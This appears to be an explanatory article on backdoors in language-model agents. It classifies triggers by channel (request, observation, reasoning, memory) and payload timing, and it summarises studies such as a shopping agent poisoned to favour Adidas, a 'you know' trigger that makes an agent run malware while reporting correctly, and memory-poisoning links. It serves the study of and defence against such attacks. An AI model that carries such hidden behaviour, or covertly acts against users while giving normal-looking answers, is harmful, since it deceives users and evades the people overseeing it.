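# Query, observation and reasoning-step triggers in backdoors against language-model agents

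## Backdoors and language-model agents

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model or agent to make it misbehave only under a certain condition, called the trigger. The behaviour the attacker wants the trigger to cause is called the payload. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers, then in language models, and from about 2023 began to study them in agents, which are language models that work through a task by repeatedly reasoning, acting with tools and reading the results. The trigger can appear in any text the agent takes in while it works, such as the user's request, a web page it opens, reasoning it wrote a few steps earlier, or notes it stored during a past task.

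### A backdoor in a classifier

The simplest backdoor sits in a classifier, a model that assigns a label to an input. Write `f` for the model, `x` for an input and `y` for its correct label. On ordinary inputs a backdoored classifier does its job:

`f(x) = y`

Once the attacker adds a trigger `t` to the same input, the answer changes to a label `y*` that the attacker picked in advance:

`f(x + t) = y*`

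The plus sign stands for any method of adding the trigger that suits the data. For images, it can mean pasting a small patch into one corner, the standard case in Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026). For text, it can mean inserting a meaningless string of characters. Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The attacker adds sentences with such a string and the wrong label to the training data, and the trained model then classifies sentences correctly unless they contain the string.

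A backdoor in a language model has the same structure as one in a classifier, except that the model produces text instead of a label. In a February post on detecting backdoored models, Microsoft (2026) describes the backdoor as a conditional instruction that the model has learned, such as to act in a certain way when a particular phrase appears. The post distinguishes this from malware in a model's files, which runs as soon as somebody loads the file, whatever the user later types. Malware scanners are built to detect the latter, but they are of little use against a learned backdoor because the rule is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned.

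### What the attacker wants, and how researchers measure it

An attacker wants the payload to appear reliably when the trigger is present and the model to behave normally otherwise, because damage to its ordinary work would give the model's owner a reason to discard it. Xu and Parhi call these two aims effectiveness and non-destructiveness. They add that the trigger and the poisoned data should look natural, and that the attack should work across datasets and model designs.

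The attack success rate measures how reliably a backdoor works. It is the share of triggered test cases in which the model or agent shows the payload, and it means little without a clean model's rate for comparison. In the image attack that Help Net Security describes, the backdoor becomes active only after the victim adapts the model to their own task. The trigger then worked close to 99% of the time. Before the adaptation, the success rate in one test was 0.10%, the same as a clean model's.

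Agents rarely give a simple baseline for measuring a backdoor's success. In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) trained shopping agents based on Llama 2, with a preference for Adidas products as the payload. In one test, an unattacked agent had a "success rate" of 9%, presumably because a normal agent sometimes buys Adidas products too. Researchers must also decide what counts as success. For an agent that should secretly favour one translation tool, Yang and colleagues measured both how often the agent used only that tool and how often it used the tool at least once. The second measure matters if the attacker owns the tool and wants to eavesdrop, since a single call is enough to expose the text.

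Researchers usually check for normal behaviour by comparing the backdoored model's scores on ordinary tasks with a clean model's. Yang and colleagues tested their shopping agents on five unrelated kinds of task and on 200 shopping requests that didn't involve sneakers, the product their attack targeted. They also trained a second clean agent on 50 extra harmless examples with the same requests as the poisoned ones, to separate the effect of the poison from that of more data.

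A backdoored agent can score well on ordinary tasks and still occasionally produce the payload when it shouldn't. The false trigger rate measures this separately, as the share of cases without the complete trigger in which the payload appears anyway. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, also lists avoiding accidental emission of the payload and preserving ordinary performance as separate goals for the attacker. The definition specifies the complete trigger because Microsoft's detection work found that fragments and corrupted versions of a trigger often activate a language-model backdoor. In some models, even a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the original phrase can do so. A test set that contains only full triggers and entirely ordinary inputs will miss these activations.

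The poisoning rate, the share of training examples or memory records that the attacker has altered, measures how much tampering an attack requires. It depends heavily on which data are counted in the total. Yang and colleagues report two rates for the largest attack on their shopping agents, in which the 50 poisoned examples made up 12.5% of the shopping data but only 2.6% of the whole training set.

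The percentage of training data that is poisoned may also be the wrong measure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that as few as 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in a model with 600 million parameters and in one with 13 billion, although the larger model trained on more than 20 times as much data. If that pattern holds for agents, a low poisoning rate in a large training set does not mean the risk is low, and the number of poisoned samples is worth reporting alongside the percentage.

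### The agent loop

An agent runs in a loop, whereas a classifier receives one input and returns one output. Backdoors against agents depend largely on what enters the model at each turn of the loop. Yang and colleagues describe the loop in terms of ReAct, a widely used design in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

The user gives a request `q`. At step `i`, the model writes a thought `t_i`, which is the reasoning text before an action, and then an action `a_i`, such as a search or a command. Because the action usually follows directly from the thought, Yang and colleagues treat the pair as one unit, `ta_i`. The harness, which is the software around the model, extracts the action from the text, runs it and adds the result to what the model reads at the next step. This result is the observation `o_i`, such as a web page, a file listing or the output of a tool. At the last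 step, `N`, the model writes its closing thought and the final answer, together `ta_N`. The trajectory is the full record of the task, from the request to the final answer.

In symbols, each step is

`ta_i ~ π(ta_i | q, ta_<i, o_<i)`

Here `π` is the model's probability distribution over possible next thoughts and actions, and `~` means that the actual thought and action are drawn from that distribution. The vertical bar means "given", and after it come the request `q` and all thoughts, actions and observations before step `i`. At the first step, the model has only `q`. The environment is described by `o_i = O(ta_i)`, where the observation `o_i` is whatever comes back when the harness executes the action.

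Everything to the right of the bar in the formula can influence the next action, so a trigger can be placed in any part of it. Each action also affects every later step, both directly and through the observation it produces. Yang and colleagues note that after a backdoor is triggered, later observations may differ from those of a clean run even though the attacker has not changed the environment.

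Many agents have a memory, which stores records of past tasks or facts for retrieval in later tasks. Xu and Parhi distinguish short-term memory, which holds recent material such as the latest prompts, from long-term memory, which keeps information over long periods. The formula has no separate symbol for memory. When the harness retrieves a record, it typically places it in the model's context, so this section treats the record as part of the context, to the right of the bar.

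### An agent that buys sneakers

We use one example throughout. A user asks an agent to buy a pair of black sneakers. The agent's first thought is that it should search the shop, and its first action is to search for black sneakers. The observation is a page of results from several brands. The agent compares price, colour and size, opens and reads one product page, and places the order. In its final answer, the agent tells the user what it bought.

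The example adapts the experiments of Yang and colleagues, who used a simulated shop called WebShop. Suppose somebody has planted a backdoor whose payload is to buy Adidas. The agent might search for Adidas sneakers from the start because the user mentioned sneakers, or it might search normally and then pick the Adidas pair because that brand appeared in the results. In both cases the user receives black sneakers and may never suspect anything, though a better or cheaper pair may have been on the page.

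In this example, ordinary customers set off the backdoor for the attacker whenever they say "buy sneakers", which they will do every day. Yang and colleagues point out that in earlier work on language models, the trigger was usually a secret that the attacker knew and used against whoever ran the model.

A backdoor can do more harm than bias a purchase, because the same loop also drives agents that edit files, run commands and hold passwords. Zeng and colleagues argue that the agent's permissions limit the damage in these cases, since one short command can fetch and start a much longer program. They also describe an obstacle for the attacker. The payload becomes an action only if it has the exact format the harness expects, so a malicious sentence in ordinary prose does nothing by itself. Harnesses expect different formats, so the same command may need different text for each one.

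### Who could plant a backdoor

Someone who supplies training traces, the recorded trajectories from which an agent learns, can mix poisoned traces in with good ones without access to the finished model. In Yang and colleagues' paper, the attacker either creates the agent's data or trains the agent.

Someone who publishes model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can train the model themselves and offer it for download. Zeng and colleagues note that people who run agents on their own hardware often use a compressed, further trained or merged copy from a public hub such as Hugging Face rather than the original release. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, used ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code with a serious security hole, in about an hour and for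 less than $100.

An attacker who can edit a model's stored weights may not need training data to plant a backdoor. Microsoft's Lazarus technique, described in Zeng and colleagues' paper, rewrites fewer than ten of a model's neurons. An insider is the most obvious threat, but Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* also lists compromised accounts, development pipelines and storage systems. Companies that build their own models are therefore exposed too.

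Finally, an attacker who can write to the agent's memory doesn't need to change the weights. The planted record has no effect until a later task causes the agent to retrieve it. This attack changes what `π` is conditioned on, whereas supplying data or tampering with weights changes `π` itself.

Memory attacks border on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that an unmodified agent will read. An injected instruction can turn a one-off injection into a lasting record by telling the agent to save something. Backdoors in the weights differ more clearly from prompt injection. Zeng and colleagues observe that a defender who controls the agent's context can at least look for injected instructions and filter them out. With a backdoor in the weights, the text that activates it can be harmless, like the word "sneakers", and contain no instruction to find.

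### Has it happened outside research?

As of November 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a trained or weight-edited backdoor in a deployed agent outside research. This is less reassuring than it would be for most kinds of attack, because a good backdoor passes ordinary tests and its victims may have nothing to report. Microsoft said in November that it had seen no attackers using Lazarus. In IT Pro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, agrees that the research warrants preparation but thinks its framing "gets ahead of the evidence". Zeng and colleagues describe a 2023 demonstration that may be the nearest thing to a release in the wild. Researchers edited a small open model to state one chosen falsehood, uploaded it to Hugging Face and showed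 that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

Criminals do attack agents and model hubs, but by more familiar means than backdoored models. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, reports 341 malicious add-ons in a marketplace for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, but these distributed ordinary malware. The security firm Synacktiv cites model files on Hugging Face that opened a remote connection to the victim's machine when loaded, which was also the work of malicious code rather than a learned rule. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises a round-up of incidents from the third quarter of 2026. Its three main cases, none of which involved a backdoored model, are agents that broke out of a test environment, worms in software packages, and an agent that published a malicious package.

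The closest real-world parallel to these backdoors involves an assistant's memory. In another February post, Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites whose links also carry a hidden request to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 distinct attempts from 31 companies, all legitimate businesses seeking promotion. If an assistant remembers and follows the request, the result is much like a backdoor, because the assistant behaves normally until a later question touches on the company's line of business. But Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they worked, and it says their effect varied between assistants and over time.

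That may be why David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, could still say in November, in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that attackers were not yet using the technique broadly and that the demonstrations came mainly from security researchers. Marketers want a recommendation, which is less serious than making an agent run a harmful tool weeks later. When Microsoft (2026) described an attack of the more serious kind in June, it labelled the scenario hypothetical.

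## Trigger location and payload timing as separate dimensions

The two versions of the Adidas backdoor differ in trigger location, the channel through which the trigger reaches the model. One is set off by the word "sneakers" in the request, the other by an Adidas product in the search results. Backdoors can also differ in payload timing, which is how many steps after the trigger appears the harmful behaviour begins. Research on classifiers did not need to distinguish trigger location or payload timing.

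### Why a classifier needs neither dimension

The argument rests on four premises:

1. A classifier receives one input, `x`, for each case.
2. It returns one output, `f(x)`, and keeps nothing for the next case.
3. A trigger works only if the model reads it.
4. A payload is something the model produces.

A classifier reads only `x` and immediately produces only `f(x)`, so a backdoor's trigger must be in `x` and its payload in `f(x)`. The trigger channel and payload timing are therefore the same for every classifier backdoor.

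Papers on classifiers use trigger "location" in a narrower sense, to mean the trigger's position within the input `x`. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) describes an image trigger as a pattern plus a mask, a grid of zeros and ones that marks where in the image the pattern goes. In text, location means the trigger word's place in the sentence, which can be fixed or random.

A text classifier normally keeps nothing between inputs, but an attacker can add memory that delays the payload. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "immediacy assumption" for the belief that a backdoor acts as soon as its trigger appears, and presents a text classifier that violates it. This required adding a module that counts how often the trigger has occurred across inputs, and a controller that suppresses the payload until the count reaches a threshold. The paper gives the example of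 a financial chatbot that answers a question about a certain stock sensibly thousands of times, then starts recommending the stock after, say, the 10,000th. On four text-classification benchmarks, the prototype stayed dormant until the threshold and then succeeded about 99% of the time.

A classifier can have payload timing if it has memory. The attacker has to change the model's structure to add that memory, because an ordinary classifier has nowhere to store a count.

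### How a trajectory opens both dimensions

Yang and colleagues extend the formula for one step of the agent loop to a whole trajectory, and express the attacker's general objective as

`max_θ E_{(q*, ta*) ~ D*} [ ∏_{i=1..N} π_θ(ta*_i | q*, ta*_<i, o*_<i) ]`

Here `θ` stands for the model's weights, `D*` for the attacker's poisoned trajectories, and `E` for the average over those trajectories. Asterisks mark elements that may differ from a clean run. `∏` multiplies one probability for each of the `N` steps, which gives the probability that the model writes the whole poisoned sequence of thoughts and actions, given the request and what the environment returns along the way. The attacker looks for weights that maximize the average of this probability, in practice by fine-tuning the model on a mixture of poisoned and clean trajectories.

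If `N` is 1, only one factor remains, `π_θ(ta*_1 | q*)`, and the agent is structured like a classifier, with the trigger in its single input and the payload in its single output. A longer task adds factors, each with a left side where a payload can appear and a right side where a trigger can appear. Observations appear only on the right because the environment produces them, so an attacker can train the model to react to a web page but not to control what the page contains.

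Yang and colleagues then introduce a starting step, `j`, the number of normal steps before the payload. With a prime for altered elements, a poisoned trajectory with a query trigger has the form

`(q', ta_1, ..., ta_j, ta'_{j+1}, ..., ta'_N)`

When `j` is 0, the agent's first thought is already malicious, as when the shopping agent decides at the outset to look for Adidas. When `j` is larger, the agent begins normally. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to delete one file. The agent correctly lists the files and changes directory, then deletes everything in the directory.

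With an observation trigger, the request `q` is unaltered and `j` is always at least 1, because the agent receives no observation until it has acted once. Yang and colleagues describe the payload as following directly after the observation that contains the trigger, so `j` records both when the trigger arrived and when the payload began. Their formula also allows a delay between the two, because the probability of step `j+1` depends on all observations up to `j`. The trigger could appear in the first search result while the payload begins only at checkout, and a single number can't record both of those times.

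### Four coordinates

Four coordinates are enough to describe a run in which one trigger sets off a backdoor:

- **Channel:** whether the trigger reaches the model through the request, an observation, its own reasoning or memory.
- **Arrival step, `s`:** 0 for a request, and `i` for the observation `o_i`.
- **Starting step, `p`:** the first step whose thought or action contains the payload, which is `j + 1` in the notation of Yang and colleagues.
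- **Final answer:** whether the payload changes what the user receives at the end.

Payload timing is `p − s`. The shopping agent that searches for Adidas from the start has the coordinates (request, 0, 1, changed). If it instead reacts to an Adidas product in its first page of results, its coordinates are (observation, 1, 2, changed).

The final answer needs its own coordinate because two backdoors can match on all the others. If the agent that secretly favours one translation tool plans to use it as soon as the user asks for a translation, its coordinates are (request, 0, 1, unchanged), which differ from the first shopping agent's only in the last entry. The user gets a correct translation even if the tool's owner is eavesdropping, so an unchanged answer doesn't rule out harm. The file-deleting agent is a borderline case. Yang and colleagues class it as an attack that changes the final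 output, but its closing message could truthfully report that the requested file is gone without mentioning the others it deleted.

The payload can't come before the trigger, so the payload step `p` must be larger than the trigger's arrival step `s` for triggers in requests and observations. For a reasoning trigger, `p` can equal `s`, since the agent writes a thought before the action of the same step. A memory trigger arrives when the harness retrieves the record, even if the attacker wrote it weeks earlier. Apart from this constraint on order, the trigger's channel and the payload's timing can vary independently. A backdoor with several triggers needs an arrival step for each, which is part of the topic of delayed and chained activation.

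The attacker doesn't fix all of these values in advance. An Adidas product might appear on the first page of results for one customer and on the third for another. The same backdoor rule covers both runs, but the trigger's arrival step differs between them.

Separating trigger location from payload timing also helps in interpreting experiments. Yang and colleagues found that, with equal numbers of poisoned examples, the observation trigger was less reliable than the query trigger, but the two attacks differed in arrival step and starting step as well as in channel. Isolating the effect of the channel would require holding the steps fixed, for example by having the query trigger's payload begin only at step 2.

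### Counting the combinations in a five-step task

Suppose that a task takes five steps. The agent receives the request before step 1 and an observation after each of the first four steps, and step 5 produces the final answer. Counting only triggers in the request and in observations, the possible starting steps are:

| Where the trigger arrives | Steps at which the payload can begin | Combinations |
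|---|---|---|
| Request | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| Observation 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| Observation 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| Observation 3 | 4, 5 | 2 |
| Observation 4 | 5 | 1 |

A five-step task has 15 combinations of trigger location and payload step, 5 with the trigger in the request and 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 with the trigger in an observation. A classifier has only one combination. A task of `N` steps has `N(N+1)/2`, so a 20-step task has 210.

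Distinguishing payloads that change the final answer from those that don't raises the count from 15 combinations to 25 cases, not counting reasoning or memory triggers. In ten of the 15 combinations, the payload begins before the last step and can either change the final answer or leave it alone, which gives 20 cases. In the other five, the payload begins in the last step, where (ignoring the closing thought) it can only be the answer itself.

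These are logical possibilities, and nobody has shown that all of them work as attacks. They matter mainly to a defender, who has to decide which step to inspect. Yang and colleagues tested how much that uncertainty weakens detection, using DAN, a detector developed for text classifiers. DAN flags outputs whose internal representations lie unusually far from those of clean examples. They ran it once without information about when the trigger appeared, and once on only the thought right after the trigger. AUROC is 50 for guessing and 100 for perfect separation. Running DAN on the right step raised its AUROC from about 74 to 81–82 for query triggers, and from 62–65 to 68–69 for observation triggers.

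Timing therefore accounted for part of the difficulty, though probably not the largest part. Even when given the right step, the detector classified more than four fifths of the poisoned cases as clean. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the length of the thoughts, in which the malicious part may be one short phrase.

### Is location only a position in the text?

A sceptic could reply that agents have only one input channel, because the model processes the request, web pages, earlier thoughts and retrieved notes as a single sequence of tokens. On this view, a trigger in an observation is just a trigger later in the sequence, like a trigger patch placed in a different corner of an image.

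This correctly describes the model's arithmetic, but an attack also depends on the system around the model. In that system, the trigger's channel determines several things that its position in the sequence does not.

The trigger's location affects who can write it. The user writes the request, while a seller may control only a product page. Robotics research already accounts for such limits. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), which tested its attack on a real TurtleBot3 robot, assumes that the attacker can alter only some of the robot's inputs. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) give the example of someone who can drive a car into view of a self-driving car's camera but can't remove a landmark from the picture.

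The channel also affects when a defender can first act. A filter can examine the request before the agent does anything, but an observation exists only after the agent has taken at least one action. If the agent edits files or sends messages, that action may already have had consequences.

Finally, the trigger's channel determines which checks can detect it. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) built a chat-model backdoor triggered by the word "dormant" in the model's own earlier reply. The attacker first asks a harmless question likely to elicit the word, such as one about volcanoes, bank accounts or seeds. In a later turn, the attacker makes a harmful request and the backdoored model complies. The user never has to type the word, so a filter that reads only the user's messages can't detect the trigger.

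The indirect channel also makes the attack less reliable. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the four models complied in 84% to 100% of cases once the word had appeared, but they used the word in only 22% to 60% of the conversations designed to elicit it. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives an overall success rate of 22% to 56% per attempt. An attacker who could type the trigger directly would avoid most of these failures.

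The channels were not perfectly separated in every model. At the same poisoning rate, Gemma refused 99% of harmful requests after an ordinary first turn, but only 83% when the attacker's question had failed to produce the word. This suggests that the question itself sometimes acted as a partial trigger.

### Earlier backdoors in reinforcement learning

A stronger objection is that none of this is new. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose a sequence of actions by receiving rewards, so backdoors against these agents have always involved multiple steps. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2023) draws the same contrast with classifiers as the argument above. A classifier's output on one case doesn't affect the next, whereas one bad move in a game can put an agent in a position from which it keeps losing.

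Research on payload timing goes back at least to *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models* (Yang, Iyer and colleagues, 2019). Its agent crosses a grid full of holes, sees only the squares around it, and normally walks to the user's destination at the top right. In one demonstration, a coloured patch came into view at step 12 and disappeared again, and from then on the agent headed for the attacker's destination at the top left. The agent could act on a trigger it no longer saw because it used an LSTM, a network that carries an internal state from step to step. Yang, Iyer and colleagues also suggested, but did not demonstrate, that the change in behaviour could be delayed, like the onset of illness after a virus's incubation period.

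In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) chose the trigger's location both in the image and in time. They added a 3-by-3-pixel patch to the upper left corner of Atari game images at selected time steps. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025%) was enough to make the agent take a chosen action. One measure, time to failure, was the number of consecutive states that needed the patch before the agent lost a life. The attacker had to keep showing the trigger, whereas the grid agent needed to see it only once.

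Later work gave attackers finer control over timing. *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) attacks an agent that assigns computing jobs to machines. The trigger is a relation between successive observations, such as a small change followed by a sharp drop, so no single observation reveals it. The payload then lasts for a number of steps the attacker sets in advance. Cui and colleagues altered only the states in which a wrong action would reduce future reward the most, and needed to poison just 0.003% of training steps. The attack in *TooBadRL* (2025) optimises the trigger's timing separately from its location in the agent's input. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), an opponent uses its own small network to decide when to activate the backdoor, and is penalised for every step it uses on the trigger.

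Researchers in this field had also considered different sources for the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues let a third party alter observations on their way to the agent. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021), the environment generates the triggers. Wang and colleagues used another player's behaviour as the trigger. In their simulated contests between two robots, the opponent activates the backdoor by standing still, and the victim's winning rate falls by 17% to 37%.

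Yang and colleagues claim that language-model agents allow "more diverse and covert forms" of backdoor than reinforcement learning. Given the reinforcement-learning results above, this claim holds better for channels than for timing. The reinforcement-learning agents had a fixed task and got their information from observations. They had no request in words, no written reasoning and no store of past records, so a trigger could reach them essentially only through observations. Their memory was a set of numbers inside the network, which an outsider could influence only through what the agent observed.

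That memory also limited how long a payload could wait. Wang and colleagues note that an LSTM's memory fades within hundreds of steps at most, so they trained their victim to lose quickly. It lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing. Yu and colleagues kept both the trigger and the payload to ten steps or fewer for a similar reason. A language-model agent instead rereads the text of its trajectory at every step, so a trigger from step 1 is still there word for word at step 30, unless the harness has shortened the record. The model may still fail to react to it.

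*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) removes timing from the mathematics of reinforcement learning by dividing the possible states of the world into normal and triggered ones. The agent's action then depends only on its current state and not explicitly on what happened earlier. The same could be done for a language-model agent by treating the whole trajectory so far as its state. This is simpler, but it hides the step at which the trigger arrived, which a defender would want to find.

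### Chat models with several turns

Chat models seem a closer precedent because they also build up text over many turns. *Exploring Backdoor Vulnerabilities of Chat Models* (Hao, Yang and Lin, 2024) spreads a trigger over two user messages, such as a question about robbery and a later one about drugs. The model refuses either question on its own but answers the second if the first came earlier in the conversation. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on Vicuna-7B. *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Triggers* (Tong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also trains backdoors that activate only when all parts of the trigger are present.

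Hao and colleagues describe the input at a given turn as a Cartesian product, combining one possible text from each earlier turn. Moving part of the trigger to another turn, or reordering the parts, therefore creates a new attack. The five-step count rests on similar reasoning.

Chronologically, though, this work is not much of a precedent, because it developed at the same time as research on backdoors in language-model agents. Hao and colleagues cite that research, and two of them also worked on the agent paper by Yang and colleagues.

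The two studies also differ in what the attacker can use. Hao and colleagues assume that the attacker can poison the user's messages but not the model's earlier replies, which stay normal and are left out of their formula. Zhang and colleagues dropped that restriction in 2026, which let the attacker use the earlier replies as a second channel. In both studies, the payload is a reply, which the user can read as soon as the model writes it. An agent, by contrast, can use the wrong tool or run a command between the request and the answer, and the user may see only the answer.

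### What is new in the agent setting

Trigger location and payload timing are both new relative to classifiers, which have one place for the trigger and one moment for the payload. Payload timing does have precedents elsewhere in machine learning. Backdoors whose effect continues after the trigger disappears date from 2019, and reinforcement-learning researchers had studied the choice of timing in detail before anyone backdoored a shopping agent. They had also begun to study who could produce a trigger, though their agents had little input besides observations.

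The stronger case for novelty is the combination of several channels, each with different writers, and actions the user may never see. The translation agent is the clearest example, since its payload is an ordinary tool call and its final answer is correct. The reinforcement-learning attacks described here mostly aim to make the agent fail at its task, so someone watching the score might notice them, whereas the translation agent's score stays about the same.

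## Triggers in the user's request

A query trigger is a trigger in the user's request. Yang and colleagues note that the few other papers on backdoored agents at the time all used query triggers. They regard this kind of attack as the traditional language-model backdoor applied to agents.

### Rare strings, ordinary phrases and topics

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a backdoor as a switch between two ways of behaving. If the switch depends only on the request `q`, the formula reduces to

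`p(a | q) = p_mal(a | q)` if `T(q) = 1`

`p(a | q) = p_benign(a | q)` if `T(q) = 0`

Here `a` is the agent's action, `p_mal` and `p_benign` are the malicious and normal distributions over actions, and `T` is the condition that selects between them. Query triggers differ in what `T` checks.

If the trigger is a rare string, `T(q)` is 1 when the request contains a sequence of characters that nobody types by accident, such as "Herical", an invented word from a robot experiment. An ordinary phrase such as "you know" is checked the same way, but people do sometimes write it. If the trigger is a topic or intention, `T(q)` is 1 when the request belongs to a certain set, such as all requests to buy sneakers, however the user words them. An attacker can narrow a topic by requiring several things at once, and Matsuoka lists combinations of two or three subject terms among the plausible triggers.

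Topic triggers used to take more work because someone had to write varied, natural poisoned examples. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) automates this with a language-model agent that proposes meaningful triggers, writes requests containing them and fine-tunes the target model on the results.

### Who sets off the backdoor

The expected number of times a payload appears is

`A = n × r × s`

where `n` is the number of requests, `r` is the share of them that satisfy `T`, and `s` is the attack success rate. Suppose a shopping agent handles 10,000 requests a day and 2% are for sneakers. A perfectly reliable sneaker backdoor then produces 200 biased purchases a day, and the attacker never has to touch the agent again. For a rare string, `r` is practically zero until somebody supplies the string on purpose.

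An attacker who chooses a rare string as the trigger needs a way to send it to the agent. Anyone can message a public customer-service agent, but very few people can use an agent restricted to a company's administrators. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) similarly points out that if the trigger is in text the agent reads outside the user's request, such as a web page, the attacker has to plant the rare string there. The paper judges ordinary strings to be the more dangerous triggers.

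A backdoor helps an attacker who can already send requests to an agent if the model would refuse an openly worded request for the same thing, or if someone reviews the requests and would notice it. The backdoor gives the attacker no permissions that the agent didn't already have.

The person who sets off a backdoor also doesn't have to be the one who planted it. Matsuoka describes a hypothetical agent that behaves normally for months until someone else supplies the triggering combination in a routine email. Topic triggers are usually set off by someone other than the attacker, such as the customers who ask for sneakers.

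The kind of trigger probably limits the choice of payload too. A shopping agent that deleted a customer's files at every mention of sneakers would soon be shut down, so a topic trigger suits a payload that victims tolerate or overlook. A rare string can trigger a far more destructive payload because the attacker decides when to use it and may need it only once.

Besides a trigger in the request, BadChain and the Plan-of-Thought backdoor need planted reasoning steps, and AgentPoison needs a poisoned record in the agent's memory.

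### Training a shopping agent to prefer Adidas

For their Query-Attack, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 2023 model Llama-2-7B-Chat on AgentInstruct, a collection of 1,866 training traces for six agent tasks. WebShop, a simulated shop, accounts for 351 of them. The other tasks are household chores in a text-based world, web navigation, questions about a knowledge graph, operating-system commands and database queries.

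The payload was to add "Adidas" to the first search and then choose only among Adidas sneakers. The researchers took some sneaker requests from WebShop and had GPT-3.5 write more. GPT-4 then produced a complete trajectory for each request, with an added instruction to search for Adidas. The researchers filtered these trajectories by hand and by quality score, which left 50 poisoned examples for training. They kept 100 other sneaker requests for testing.

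| Poisoned traces | Attack success rate | Shopping reward on sneaker requests | Sneaker requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 65.4 | 86% |
| 0, plus 50 harmless traces | 0% | 61.8 | 84% |
| 5 | 37% | 49.7 | 81% |
| 10 | 51% | 64.2 | 91% |
| 20 | 73% | 56.9 | 89% |
| 30 | 83% | 46.6 | 79% |
| 40 | 100% | 56.5 | 90% |
| 50 | 100% | 48.3 | 94% |

Five poisoned traces, 0.3% of the training data, were enough for a success rate of 37%. That would be a mediocre result for a rare-string trigger, but in the imaginary shop above it still means 74 biased purchases a day. A 37% rate may even suit the attacker better than 100%, since a tester who sees 37 pairs of Adidas in 100 orders could attribute them to the brand's popularity.

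The shopping reward measures how well a purchase fits the request. It was about 13 points lower with 50 poisoned traces than with 50 harmless ones. Yang and colleagues give two reasons: the best sneakers for a request may come from another brand, and if no Adidas pair has the right colour or size, the agent may keep opening and closing product pages until it runs out of turns. The reward did not fall steadily as the number of poisoned traces rose. It was much lower with 5 than with 10, although the agent with 5 chose Adidas less often, so part of the variation is probably noise.

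The share of completed requests would hardly have helped the shop's owner detect the backdoor. The agent with 50 poisoned traces completed 94% of requests, more than either clean agent, even though it served customers worse. Testing other products would not have helped much either. On the 200 shopping requests without sneakers, the poisoned agent's reward was 60.8, compared with 61.7 for the agent with 50 harmless traces.

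Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack can also harm the agent's performance on other tasks, because training it to start differently on sneaker requests may affect how it starts those tasks. The evidence is mixed. The agent trained on 50 poisoned traces succeeded on about 24% of database queries and 12% of operating-system commands, compared with 28% and about 16% for the agent given harmless traces. The knowledge-graph score fell from 18.0 to 12.2, but harmless traces alone lowered it to 14.2. On household chores, the attacked agent did slightly better than the agent given harmless traces, and the agent with only 5 poisoned traces scored lowest (74%).

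The researchers then widened the trigger to shirts, boots, shoes, clothing and other goods that Adidas sells. With 50 poisoned traces, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 68%. They suspect that clean traces in the training data weakened the attack, because some showed the agent buying similar goods from other brands. An attacker who wants a broad trigger would have to outweigh or remove those counterexamples.

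Adding about 3,800 general chat examples to the training data hardly weakened the original attack, which still succeeded 99% of the time. On shopping requests without sneakers, the poisoned agent's reward was 44.3, compared with 53.4 for a clean agent trained with the same chat data. The comparison didn't include an agent trained with harmless extra traces, so it's unclear how much of the difference the poison caused.

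The sneaker backdoor also misfired occasionally. Across the 200 requests without sneakers, the attacked agents bought Adidas in one or two cases each, and the clean agents in none. All the misfires involved shoes. The false trigger rate of 1% or less therefore depends on how many of the 200 requests were for shoes, and it might be much higher on a test set of only shoe requests. The misfires also suggest that the model had learned to respond to more than the word "sneakers", presumably because it represents "shoes" and "sneakers" in similar ways.

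### "You know" as a trigger for malware

In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) used the ordinary phrase "you know" as a trigger. In what they call an active attack, the attacker types the trigger into an agent that somebody else has deployed. Their target agent carried out tasks on a Linux system, such as counting the files in a directory. When a request ended with the trigger, the agent was meant to download and run a malicious file, then return to the task.

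The user could therefore receive a correct file count from an agent that had just installed malware. The attack is (request, 0, 1, unchanged) in the coordinates introduced earlier. Anyone reading the agent's reasoning could easily spot it, at least in the published training example, where the thought before the download mentions the trigger.

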